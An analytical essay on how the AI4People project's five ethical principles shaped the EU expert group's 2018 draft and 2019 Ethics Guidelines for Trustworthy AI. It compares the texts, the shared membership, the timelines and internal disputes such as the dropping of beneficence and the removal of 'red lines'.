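# How AI4People influenced the EU expert group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

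## AI4People, the expert group and their tasks

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are voluntary principles and practical requirements for people who develop or deploy artificial intelligence in the European Union. A group of 52 independent experts wrote them for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and published the final text on 8 April 2019. In November 2018 a smaller project called AI4People had proposed five ethical principles for AI, and four of them have close counterparts in the Guidelines. AI4People's chair, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and three of his co-authors were also members of the Commission's expert group. Atomium-EISMD, the Brussels think tank that first ran AI4People, claims on this basis that the expert group "fully adopted" AI4People's framework and that the Commission created the group on AI4People's advice.

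### Who set up and paid for AI4People

The project began with a meeting in 2017 between Floridi, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, the president of the think tank Atomium-EISMD (European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy). They met at its Next Generation Internet Summit, part of a pilot project supported by the European Parliament and the Commission. Atomium-EISMD also names Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, and Robert Madelin, who had spent decades in British and EU administration, as founders.

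Sources disagree about when AI4People started. Exeter College, Floridi's college at Oxford, gives November 2017, while Atomium-EISMD (2018) announced a launch at the European Parliament on 20 February 2018. According to the project's roadmap, Floridi and Atomium-EISMD's staff started on a working agenda in November and presented it at the February meeting, which explains most of the difference. More than 50 delegates from companies and civil society organisations joined the discussion at that meeting. The project's stated aim was to draft ethical guidelines that would help in designing policy, and to leave new regulation to others.

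AI4People was supported by Atomium-EISMD and eight founding members: Audi, Elsevier, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Intesa Sanpaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft. The think tank names these companies without giving sums. It also planned for the framework to integrate contributions from academics, civil society and "relevant business actors", all of whom could join a discussion forum. Separately, Audi counted Floridi among the members of its own network of AI experts. In the preprint of their paper, Floridi and colleagues thanked Atomium-EISMD for its "generous support" and the partners and forum members for their feedback, and took sole responsibility for the contents. None of this shows that a company changed a principle, but companies did have a regular way to comment on the text while the committee was writing it.

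### From 47 principles to five

A scientific committee of 12, chaired by Floridi, drafted *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). Most members were academics, but others came from IBM Research, the internet company Naver and the trade association Digital Europe. The committee saw little use in writing another list of principles from scratch, so it set out to combine existing lists.

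They started from six documents:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference that the Future of Life Institute organised;
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from a 2017 forum at the University of Montreal;
- the general principles in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE;
- the March 2018 statement of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a Commission advisory body;
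- five principles for an AI code that a committee of the British House of Lords proposed in April 2018;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups.

Together these yielded 47 principles. The committee then compared them with the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out for medicine: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Floridi and colleagues chose bioethics because they considered it the branch of applied ethics most similar to digital ethics. Both fields deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. The four principles fit well but did not cover everything, so the committee added a fifth to cover the rest.

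Most of this work was finished by the summer. *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, by Cowls and Floridi, dated 19 June 2018, had already derived the same five principles from 44 principles in five documents, without those of the Partnership on AI. Cowls and Floridi had left out five of the 23 Asilomar principles because they concerned the practicalities of AI research. The date matters for any claim of influence because the Commission's expert group first met about a week later. Floridi and colleagues left the fuller account of how they selected and assessed the documents to a separate article, so a reader of the framework alone cannot retrace how they sorted each of the 47 principles.

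Beneficence, the principle of doing good, covers the well-being of people and the planet and the preservation of human dignity. The committee took the demand that AI promote "the well-being of all sentient creatures" from the Montreal Declaration.

Non-maleficence means doing no harm. Floridi and colleagues separated it from beneficence because all six documents warn about misuse or overuse as well as calling for shared benefits. The principle applies whether the harm comes from human intent or from a machine's unpredicted behaviour. The Asilomar Principles contain some of the most specific warnings, including those about the danger of an AI arms race and the need for caution about the upper limits of future AI capabilities.

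Autonomy needed more adaptation. In medicine, it is a patient's right to decide about treatment, and patients usually lose it against their will, for instance by losing mental capacity. People who use AI hand over decisions willingly. AI4People's committee therefore defined autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. The House of Lords committee contributed a narrower rule, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

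Justice in medicine usually concerns the distribution of resources such as new treatments. For AI, Floridi and colleagues found three senses of justice: correcting past wrongs such as unfair discrimination, ensuring that people can share the benefits, and preventing new harms to existing social structures. Their example of the third is the EGE's call to defend solidarity, including mutual assistance through social insurance and healthcare. This call appears in none of the other five documents.

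The committee also found a demand in all six documents, under different names, that people be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and hold someone responsible for those decisions. None of the four bioethical principles covers this, so the committee added a fifth principle, which it called explicability.

In addition to its principles, AI4People made 20 recommendations, mainly for policymakers, who were to carry out some directly and enable others to carry out the rest. One was to create an EU oversight agency, modelled on the European Medicines Agency, to evaluate and supervise AI products. Another was to set up a redress process for people harmed by AI, possibly with an "AI ombudsperson" to audit allegedly unfair uses. Creating the oversight agency would require legislation, which is slightly at odds with the project's stated wish to keep out of regulation.

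### The EGE statement

One of AI4People's six sources also reached the Commission's expert group directly. The EGE had 15 members at the time, specialists in the ethics of science and technology, and it published its statement on 9 March 2018. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) contains nine principles, which its members based on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights:

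- human dignity
- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
- democracy
- rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

The EGE's members put "autonomous" in quotation marks whenever they applied it to machines because they believed only humans can have autonomy in the ethical sense.

According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), the EGE's rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven, presented the statement at the expert group's first meeting, and Floridi had sent apologies. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) calls the statement the group's first theoretical input and adds that the members continued to build on it. Smuha coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so this is an insider's account, although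 a personal one.

If an idea appears in the EGE's statement, in AI4People's framework and in the Guidelines, the expert group may have taken it directly from the EGE, which makes AI4People's influence harder to trace. The arrangement of the principles is better evidence of that influence than their content. The EGE's nine principles do not follow the pattern of medical ethics, and they include no separate principle for understanding AI. The EGE treated transparency as part of autonomy, reasoning that users who cannot see what a system is doing cannot step in to stop it, and grouped accountability with the rule of law.

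### The expert group's mandate and rules

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence on 14 June 2018, with 52 members from civil society, universities and industry (*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, 2021). It chose the members through an open call. According to Smuha, they covered 28 countries, and 44 percent were women.

There is little evidence for AI4People's claim that it prompted the group's creation. The Commission published the call for experts, which included the group's mandate, on 9 March 2018, 17 days after AI4People's launch and three months before Cowls and Floridi's first version of the principles. Smuha traces the Commission's AI strategy, which included the group, to an invitation from the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Private conversations may have played some role,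 but the published sequence does not suggest that AI4People's work came first.

The expert group was to write ethics guidelines for practitioners, meaning people and organisations that develop or deploy AI, and then policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and member states. AI4People had put principles and policy advice into a single paper, but the expert group split them into two documents, and the group's policy recommendations appeared only in June 2019. Because AI4People's 20 recommendations were policy advice, they had more to do with the group's second task than with the Guidelines.

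The Commission asked the group to take inspiration from existing guidance, build on it and go beyond it. Smuha lists AI4People among the earlier non-governmental efforts, along with the Asilomar Principles, the Partnership on AI and the Montreal Declaration. The group had only six months from its first meeting to produce a first draft, due at the end of 2018, and three more months to revise it. Smuha reports heavy criticism of this timetable, some of it from the group's members.

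Under its rules of procedure, the group adopted documents by consensus and could vote only if consensus failed. A member who disagreed could withhold their signature and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Consensus applied to the document as a whole, and according to a note on the first page of the Guidelines, not every member agrees with every statement. Under these rules, Floridi and his three co-authors could propose AI4People's principles but not get them adopted against determined opposition.

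The group's results are not binding, since Commission expert groups cannot make law and the Commission is free to use or ignore their advice. However, the Commission endorsed this group's work unusually fast, with a formal communication on the day the Guidelines appeared. Smuha notes that expert reports rarely receive such a communication.

### The three layers of the Guidelines

The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Their three chapters progress from abstract to concrete guidance.

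The first chapter contains four principles, which the group grounded in the EU Charter and in international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. (The December 2018 draft had five.) In the second chapter the group derived seven requirements from the principles. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them along these lines:

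1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper oversight of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
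5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to all, regardless of disability.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is sustainable.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

The third chapter is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions that a practitioner can ask about a particular system. The group had doubts about releasing the list so early, because its members had wanted to try it on a few real uses first but ran out of time. They therefore persuaded the Commission to run a trial with outside organisations in the second half of 2019.

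AI4People went straight from principles to public policy, so its paper has nothing that corresponds closely to the second and third layers. If the expert group took its ethical structure from AI4People, the evidence should be in the four principles at the top.

### March 2018 to April 2019

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2018 | The EGE publishes its nine principles; the Commission opens its call for experts |
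| 25 April 2018 | The Commission presents its AI strategy |
| 14 June 2018 | The Commission establishes the expert group |
| 19 June 2018 | Cowls and Floridi circulate the first version of the five principles |
| 27 June 2018 | The expert group meets for the first time (Smuha gives 28 June) |
| 26 November 2018 | AI4People's paper appears |
| 18 December 2018 | The expert group publishes its draft and opens a six-week consultation, which draws more than 500 comments |
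| March 2019 | The expert group presents the finished Guidelines to the Commission |
| 8 April 2019 | The expert group publishes the Guidelines, and the Commission welcomes them the same day |

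## The December 2018 draft: all five principles adopted

The expert group (AI HLEG) openly adopted AI4People's framework in its first draft. The section on ethical principles in AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, in the same order as AI4People's paper. The group stated there that AI4People had "proposed and justified" all five.

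The group first mentioned the EGE's nine principles, then explained that AI4People had condensed those nine and 36 others into five. It said it followed AI4People because it believed in "the benefits of convergence", meaning that a short list could cover most of what earlier groups had proposed and make their shared aims clearer. The choice also suited the group's plans, since its members saw practical guidance as their own contribution and did not want to publish yet another list of values. With six months to write a draft, they had good reason to use an existing synthesis.

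### Four footnotes and a smaller loan

The expert group cited the paper by Floridi and colleagues in four footnotes, all in the section on principles:

- footnote 5 gives the full reference, with all 13 authors, where the group introduces the project;
- footnote 9 repeats the reference for the statement that AI4People proposed and justified the five principles;
- footnote 11 credits the paper with the concept of "environmental friendliness";
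- footnote 15 credits it with the term "explicability".

The draft does not cite the paper anywhere else. Its opening summary lists the five principles without naming AI4People, so a reader who stopped there would have thought the group had devised them.

The drafters also followed the paper closely in another footnote, which lists the six documents that AI4People had compared, partly in AI4People's own words (the Asilomar principles, for instance, were "developed under the auspices of" the Future of Life Institute). The list includes the Partnership on AI, which was missing from Cowls and Floridi's version of June 2018, so whoever wrote the footnote was working from a later text, either the published paper or a manuscript of it.

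The two texts give different numbers for the principles that AI4People surveyed. In the draft, nine from the EGE and 36 others make 45, but Floridi and colleagues counted 47, which would leave 38 others. The June version has 44, which would leave 35. The draft's 36 matches neither and may be a slip.

In footnote 11, the expert group credited Floridi and colleagues' paper with a small but specific idea, environmentally friendly AI. The paper had recommended that the EU give financial incentives for AI that is "not merely sustainable but favourable to the environment", meaning that it leaves the environment better off rather than just doing no lasting damage. The expert group used the idea under non-maleficence, suggesting that developing such AI might count as part of avoiding harm. It fits a little awkwardly there, because leaving the environment better off is a way of doing good. The recommendation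 is the twelfth of AI4People's 20, so at least one of the drafters had read well past the five principles.

### New text under the old labels

The expert group wrote most of the text under each label itself. Floridi and colleagues had organised non-maleficence around privacy, security and "capability caution", meaning care about how powerful AI might become. The expert group kept privacy and security but listed them with dignity, integrity, liberty and safety as things that AI systems should protect by design. It distinguished physical, psychological, financial and social harm. It also added dangers to society that AI4People had not discussed under this principle, such as threats to the democratic process and freedom of expression, ideological polarisation, and people losing the ability to refuse AI services.

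Capability caution is missing from the group's version of the principle. A separate section on critical concerns, which does not cite AI4People, covers an arms race in autonomous weapons and AI that might improve itself without supervision. The members could not agree on how concerning the section's topics were and asked the public for comments. These warnings were among the most disputed subjects in the expert group, although AI4People had included them in a principle on which all its sources broadly agreed.

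Justice changed in a similar way. Of the three senses AI4People had found, the sharing of benefits carries over most clearly. The expert group wanted the positive and negative effects of AI spread evenly, with equal opportunity of access to education, goods, services and technology. It also wanted developers to keep individuals and minority groups free from bias and stigmatisation. But its text on justice contains nothing about using AI to correct past wrongs or about protecting social insurance and healthcare.

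The group added effective redress to the principle of justice. If an AI system causes harm, users must be able to obtain a remedy. This duty applies to each system, whereas AI4People had only recommended redress to policymakers. The expert group may have taken the idea from AI4People or from fundamental rights, since its own section on rights includes a right to have decisions made by AI systems reviewed.

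Attention to vulnerable groups is a clearer addition. Under non-maleficence, the expert group asked for greater care towards children, minorities, disabled people, elderly people and immigrants, and for their inclusion in the design process. Under justice, it warned against making vulnerable people more vulnerable. It also pointed to imbalances of power or information, such as those between employers and employees. AI4People's paper contains remarks on inequality and on diversity in research, but no comparable passage. The expert group included representatives of consumers, trade unions and blind people, who may well have pressed for this, although the draft does not attribute passages to individual members.

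On autonomy, AI4People had focused on the power to delegate decisions and take them back. The expert group instead wrote about freedom from subordination to AI systems and listed rights for users, including the right to know they are dealing with AI and the right to opt out. Under beneficence, it included "wealth maximization" among the ways AI can improve well-being, which is more commercial than anything in AI4People's account of that principle.

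The expert group also based the principles on fundamental rights, which AI4People had not done. It called these rights the "bedrock" of ethical principles and gave one example of the connection, in which respect for human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy and informed consent puts autonomy into practice. It did not derive the other four principles this way. The draft therefore justifies the principles in two ways, from fundamental rights and from AI4People's survey, but only the survey explains why there should be exactly these five.

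AI4People's influence is much weaker in the rest of the draft. The second chapter lists ten requirements, including data governance, robustness, safety and privacy, which the group derived from its rights, principles and values. None of the ten is devoted to doing good, although beneficence is the first of the principles. The third chapter turns the requirements into questions for developers. The group had no model for these chapters in AI4People's paper, which follows its principles with policy proposals, while the draft goes on to engineering and management.

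### The people in both groups

Four of the paper's 13 authors were also members of the expert group: Floridi, Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Francesca Rossi of IBM. They made up less than a tenth of the group. The trade association DigitalEurope had one person among the paper's authors, Patrice Chazerand, and another in the expert group, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl.

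None of these people led the work on the principles. In slides for its October 2018 meeting in Helsinki, AI HLEG (2018) listed "Aimee & Nicolas" as rapporteurs for the section on core values. Going by the member list, they were Aimee van Wynsberghe of TU Delft and Nicolas Petit of the University of Liège, neither of whom co-wrote AI4People's paper. Dignum was a rapporteur for the section on implementation, and Bonefeld-Dahl for the checklist.

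The same two rapporteurs were still in charge a month later. According to the AI HLEG (2018) agenda for 8 November, their subgroup met in the afternoon, when Dignum and Bonefeld-Dahl were due to lead other subgroups in other rooms. However, in the slides for that meeting, AI HLEG (2018) asked every member to join the core writing teams of two subgroups, so Floridi, Chatila or Rossi could easily have written part of the principles section. Dignum could also have contributed between meetings. The slides and agendas do not show who joined which team.

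The group's second round of writing was due on 16 November, ten days before AI4People's paper appeared, and the third on 3 December, a week after it. The members met on 13 and 14 December, and the draft came out on 18 December. The reference in footnote 5 includes the journal's volume and page numbers, so someone probably completed it in the last three weeks before the draft's release, or got the details from the paper's authors. Shared membership is a good explanation for why four footnotes cite such a new paper, but not the only possible one, because the June version of the principles was already in circulation and any member could have proposed it.

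AI HLEG also sought material for both of its documents from non-members, inviting people from its reserve list and a few outside experts to a workshop in September 2018.

Shared membership gave AI4People's authors the opportunity to promote their framework, and gave the expert group people who could explain it. It does not show that they proposed the framework, or that the other members accepted it because of them. The expert group could also have influenced AI4People, since the four authors attended its meetings while AI4People was finishing its paper. This is unlikely for the five principles, because Cowls and Floridi had set them out eight days before the expert group first met. For the later recommendations, such as the one on redress, the dates are consistent with influence in either direction.

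A first-hand account of the drafting would be stronger evidence than the membership lists. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the final text "a compromise of which I am not proud" in a commentary reproduced on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* page. His remark is consistent with a document that had many writers, but it does not show who chose the principles.

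### The EGE's earlier start

The EGE had a more official route into the group's work. When it published its statement in March 2018, TU Delft, the university of its rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven, announced that the statement would form the "cornerstone" of the coming guidelines (*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018)). The description of the group's task in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* also refers to building on the work of the EGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, but does not mention AI4People.

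At the first meeting, in June, van den Hoven's presentation came shortly before a 90-minute session on themes and principles for the guidelines, according to the agenda in the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018). The members split into four groups and worked from notes listing possible priorities. According to the Commission's minutes, they agreed that the framework should concentrate on what is unique to AI and not repeat existing rights, and they strongly supported human control. AI4People and bioethics do not appear in the summary of this discussion, although Chatila, Dignum and Rossi attended the meeting.

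This supports Smuha's view that the group started from the EGE's statement. She mentioned AI4People only in a footnote, but she was explaining how the group came to its final text and did not trace the draft's five principles. Her account is strong evidence for the order of events, since it matches the minutes, but the draft is better evidence for the origin of the five principles, because the group stated there where it had found them.

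The two accounts are compatible. The EGE's statement came first and helped direct the group towards fundamental rights, while AI4People supplied the list that the group used to organise its ethical principles.

Some of the people involved were also connected. Van den Hoven was scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute, one of Dignum's affiliations in AI4People's paper. Van Wynsberghe, who led the work on the principles, was at the same university. These connections make it harder to treat the EGE and AI4People as two independent sources, though they do not show that anyone in Delft promoted AI4People's framework.

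### Palladino's study of the members

A broader explanation is that many members held similar views before they began to write. In *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, Palladino investigated whether the expert group was an epistemic community, the political science term for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

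Palladino first collected the members' biographies and CVs and linked any two people who had belonged to the same organisation. Of the 52 members, 29 formed one connected network, seven, mostly from private companies, formed a smaller one, and 16 had no such links. The larger network had three clusters: technical and academic members, many of them active in IEEE; people with experience at IBM; and people from EU bodies and Europe-wide organisations.

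The second step was to compare what the members had said about AI. Palladino found usable statements for 40 of them, coded the ideas by hand and linked members to the ideas they had expressed. This produced a single connected network, although members from business warned against heavy rules while those from civil society wanted specific laws. The most common idea, which 28 members expressed, was that AI has both potential and risks. Twenty-three members mentioned transparency, 22 mentioned fundamental rights and 15 mentioned explicability. Palladino concluded that the group contained an epistemic community with a strong commitment to fundamental rights.

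AI4People has a small part in Palladino's study. Palladino lists its framework, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the Asilomar principles among the texts that several members of the expert group had written or signed, and treats these texts as signs of a community that existed before the group. The AI4People paper is weaker evidence for this because it appeared five months after the group started work. Palladino also preferred statements from before the group's creation but used later ones where necessary, so some of the agreement may have developed inside the group.

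The study makes it plausible that the members would have agreed on privacy, transparency and fairness without AI4People. It does not explain why they adopted a medical framework with a fifth principle added, and the citations remain better evidence on that question. Palladino could not reconstruct the discussions behind the group's documents because the Commission had not published transcripts of the meetings.

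## The April 2019 Guidelines: four principles and a footnote

The expert group met four more times between publishing its draft and finishing the Guidelines. In those three months it removed the principle of beneficence, renamed three of the other four principles and moved its mention of AI4People from the main text to a footnote.

| | The draft (December 2018) | The Guidelines (April 2019) |
|---|---|---|
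| Doing good | Beneficence, first of five principles | No principle; well-being appears elsewhere in the text |
| Avoiding harm | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm, with more on technical robustness and malicious use |
| Self-determination | Autonomy, with a right to opt out | Respect for human autonomy, now first, with human oversight |
| Fair treatment | Justice | Fairness, with a right to contest decisions |
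| Understanding AI | Explicability | Explicability |
| Order of the list | AI4People's | That of the corresponding rights in the EU Charter |
| Source named in the main text | The EGE, then AI4People for the five principles | The EGE; AI4People only in footnote 24 |

The Guidelines replaced two names from medical ethics, calling non-maleficence "prevention of harm" and justice "fairness", but kept most of the content of both principles. Prevention of harm still covers vulnerable people and the environment. Fairness still means spreading benefits and burdens evenly, avoiding bias and offering redress. The expert group also added that AI could make society fairer if developers avoid unfair bias, which is closer to AI4People's idea of correcting past wrongs than anything in the draft's text on justice.

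### What survived of beneficence

In the draft, beneficence covered both well-being and prosperity. The Guidelines still call for AI systems to improve well-being, in a single sentence just before the list of principles. The passage on prosperity is now in the chapter's introduction, where it describes what trustworthy AI can achieve.

The most substantial remnant of the draft's principle of doing good is the sixth of the Guidelines' seven requirements, societal and environmental well-being. The draft had no matching requirement. The group added one to the Guidelines but dropped the principle, and tied the requirement to fairness and prevention of harm instead. According to Smuha's outline, the requirement includes "environmental friendliness", a term the draft credited to AI4People but the Guidelines don't.

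Removing beneficence matters most for AI that is harmless but isn't useful. A system that injures nobody, treats everyone fairly, leaves people in control and can be explained satisfies all four principles even if it benefits no one. It would not have satisfied a list that included beneficence.

### Autonomy in three texts

The principle of autonomy changed twice, and each version gives control to different people when, for example, a bank uses AI to decide on loans.

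Floridi and colleagues called their version a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people have the power to delegate decisions and take them back. They expected people to delegate for strong reasons, such as efficacy. In the bank, the model best describes the staff, who might let the system handle routine applications and overrule it when they disagree. The applicant has delegated nothing. Floridi and colleagues recognised that people do not share this power equally, and treated the consequences as a matter for the principle of justice.

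The AI HLEG's draft gave the applicant more control. Users would have had a right to withdraw later, as well as the rights to know about the AI and to opt out. Taken literally, the draft would have required the bank to offer an alternative to any applicant who refused automated decision-making. A footnote added a right for people to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate in their workplace.

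The general right to opt out is missing from the principle in the Guidelines. The group asked instead that the division of tasks between people and AI leave meaningful room for human choice, and that people oversee the system's work. The first of the seven requirements describes three ways to do this:

- human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision;
- human-on-the-loop: a person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation;
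- human-in-command: a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it, if at all.

The bank would again have most of the control. The applicant would keep a narrower right, already in EU data protection law, not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects.

Human-in-command is close to AI4People's model, because it includes the choice not to use a system and the power to override it. But the group did not need AI4People for this. Its members had strongly supported human control at their first meeting, and the draft already had a separate requirement for human oversight, with stricter governance for more autonomous systems. Neither version of the principle states AI4People's distinctive idea, that delegating is itself a decision which people must be able to reverse.

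### From AI4People to the EU Charter

The group credited AI4People in the main text of its draft, but the main text of the April 2019 Guidelines names only the EGE, whose work the group says it builds on. Footnote 24 mentions AI4People's survey of existing principles and gives the full reference, but the group no longer presents the project as the source of its own list.

In footnote 25 the group linked each principle to the EU Charter, which also determined the new order:

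- respect for human autonomy: dignity and liberty (Articles 1 and 6);
- prevention of harm: physical and mental integrity (Article 3);
- fairness: non-discrimination, solidarity and justice (Article 21 onwards);
- explicability: rights relating to justice, such as the right to an effective remedy (Article 47).

These links are reasonable, but they do not explain why there are exactly these four principles. The Charter also protects privacy and personal data, in Articles 7 and 8, and a group starting from the Charter alone could easily have made privacy a principle. The EGE made it one, and did not list explicability as a separate principle. The list in the Guidelines is AI4People's list with beneficence removed and autonomy moved to first place. The group probably kept the draft's principles and gave them a new justification.

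The group had already relied on fundamental rights in the draft. The main change was that it stopped offering AI4People's survey as a second justification. Smuha describes the rights-based approach as an important step towards agreement among members with very different backgrounds, and argues that human rights are among the best candidates for values that people outside Europe could also accept.

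### Reasons for the changes

The group received at least 500 comments from the consultation and heard the views of the member states' representatives on 22 January 2019. According to Smuha, commenters generally considered the draft a good start. They asked for closer links between the chapters, more attention to context, and advice on conflicts between principles. They also found the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, because they thought the same standards should apply to AI from elsewhere. Some thought the tone was too negative, and others thought it was too optimistic.

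Individual responses were just as varied. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights organisation, praised the group's rights-based approach. The European Humanist Federation objected in its *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* that the introduction left out key elements or treated them too briefly. The European Commission's *Comments from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines* records a warning from the German Evangelical Church against using ethics as an instrument for economic ends, but the final Guidelines kept the phrase "wealth maximization".

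Many commenters complained that the draft confused legal duties with ethical ones, and these comments are the most clearly connected to the change of source. In response, the group set up a small legal task force to go through the text and separate the two. The draft had given Trustworthy AI two components, ethical purpose and technical robustness. The group split the first into lawful and ethical AI, making three. Relying on the Charter alone for the principles suited this tidier structure, though Smuha does not link the new structure to the demotion of AI4People.

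Smuha writes that whether to include beneficence was one of the most controversial points in the group. She adds that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on such points, so company opposition alone probably does not explain why the duty to do good was dropped. She does not report the arguments on either side.

Neither Smuha nor the Guidelines give a reason for the removal. If the group recorded one, the most likely place is the summary of comments and responses that it published with the Guidelines. The introduction to the first chapter offers a partial explanation. In it, the group distinguished two purposes of AI ethics, protecting people and encouraging innovation that serves good ends, and wrote that its text mostly concerned the first. Beneficence belongs to the second. It would also have been hard to make beneficence binding on every project, since the developer of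 a chess program, for example, may have no social benefit in mind.

### Oxford's claim of influence

The final text later became evidence in the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine British universities' public funding. In 2021, universities submitted case studies of their research's effects outside academia. The University of Oxford's case study *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age* credits Floridi with having "influenced the influencers", among them the European Commission.

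To support its claim about the Commission, Oxford cites pages 11 and 12 of the Guidelines, which refer to Floridi's work in two footnotes. Footnote 24 is on AI4People, and footnote 27 recommends Floridi's article *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* as further reading on why ethics demands more than obeying the law. Oxford lists a different article on soft ethics, about the EU's data protection regulation, among the research behind its claim.

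These references show that the expert group knew Floridi's work, but not that it influenced the Commission. Oxford attached them to a sentence about AI4People's 20 policy recommendations, but neither reference shows that anyone acted on those recommendations. Independent experts, not the Commission, wrote the Guidelines. The case study doesn't mention that Floridi was a member of the group that cited him.

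Oxford could have made a stronger case by citing the December draft, in which the group openly adopted AI4People's principles. It could also have asked a Commission official or another member of the group for a statement. It supported its claims about the House of Lords, Microsoft and the Vatican with letters from people there, but supplied none for the Commission.

### Long-term risks and the authors' own influence

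AI4People's authors could also affect the Guidelines by arguing in meetings for points that had little to do with their framework. The best-documented example is the dispute over long-term risks, although there is little evidence of their part in it.

AI HLEG's draft included a passage on three speculative developments: artificial consciousness, machines that form and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group thought these might be very unlikely but could be very harmful, and suggested investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. According to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, an article AlgorithmWatch published in English, Floridi and Dignum threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in the text. The journalists had interviewed several members, including Metzinger, who had helped write the passage, but they name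 no source for the threat and give no response from Floridi or Dignum.

Smuha confirms that the dispute was serious. The members argued about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether to count these two technologies among those risks. Smuha does not say who took which side.

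A short version of the section remains near the end of the Guidelines, with a call for regular assessment of long-term concerns, so Klöver and Fanta exaggerate when they write that it "disappeared completely". The specific examples are now in a footnote, where the group notes that many of its members consider them unrealistic.

If the account of the threat is correct, two of AI4People's authors opposed including a concern that their own paper had recorded under non-maleficence. The paper was summarising other people's principles there, so the two positions are not strictly inconsistent. But the episode would be an example of these authors' influence rather than the framework's.

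### The dispute over red lines

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops and proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the Guidelines.

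Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies or their associations, and only four experts in ethics, among the group's 52. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, held Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope chiefly responsible for the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the published account gives only one side.

The texts support part of it. In the draft, AI HLEG wrote that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The Guidelines permit scoring if it is clearly justified and the measures are proportionate and fair. All four proposed red lines remain as topics in a section on critical concerns, the heading the group had already used for them in the draft.

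Metzinger also went too far in complaining that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. In its new passage on trade-offs, which Smuha quotes, the group states that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and nobody may balance them against other interests. It also says that a system should not go ahead in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The Guidelines therefore set limits in principle, but leave developers and users to decide which systems exceed them.

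AI4People's framework could not have settled this dispute. Floridi and colleagues had recommended that policymakers assess, with public participation, which tasks should not be delegated to AI, but had not listed any themselves.

### "Ethics washing" and the replies

Metzinger called the wider pattern "ethics washing", meaning that companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. He accused politicians of sometimes using ethics as a substitute for regulation too. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

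Metzinger was less critical of the principles. Haggstrom, who had worked with him on text that was left out of the Guidelines, quoted him the day after publication as calling the legal basis in European values "excellent" and the selection of principles "at least acceptable". He believed the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. He therefore had little criticism of the part of the Guidelines that AI4People influenced most.

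Smuha answered both charges without naming Metzinger. On the concept of trust, she pointed to a new paragraph in the Guidelines that applies trustworthiness to the people and processes around an AI system as well as the technology. On ethics washing, she argued that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that the Commission had never promised to hold off on new ones. In June 2019 the expert group recommended exploring binding rules for its critical concerns, and considering mandatory auditing and prior oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

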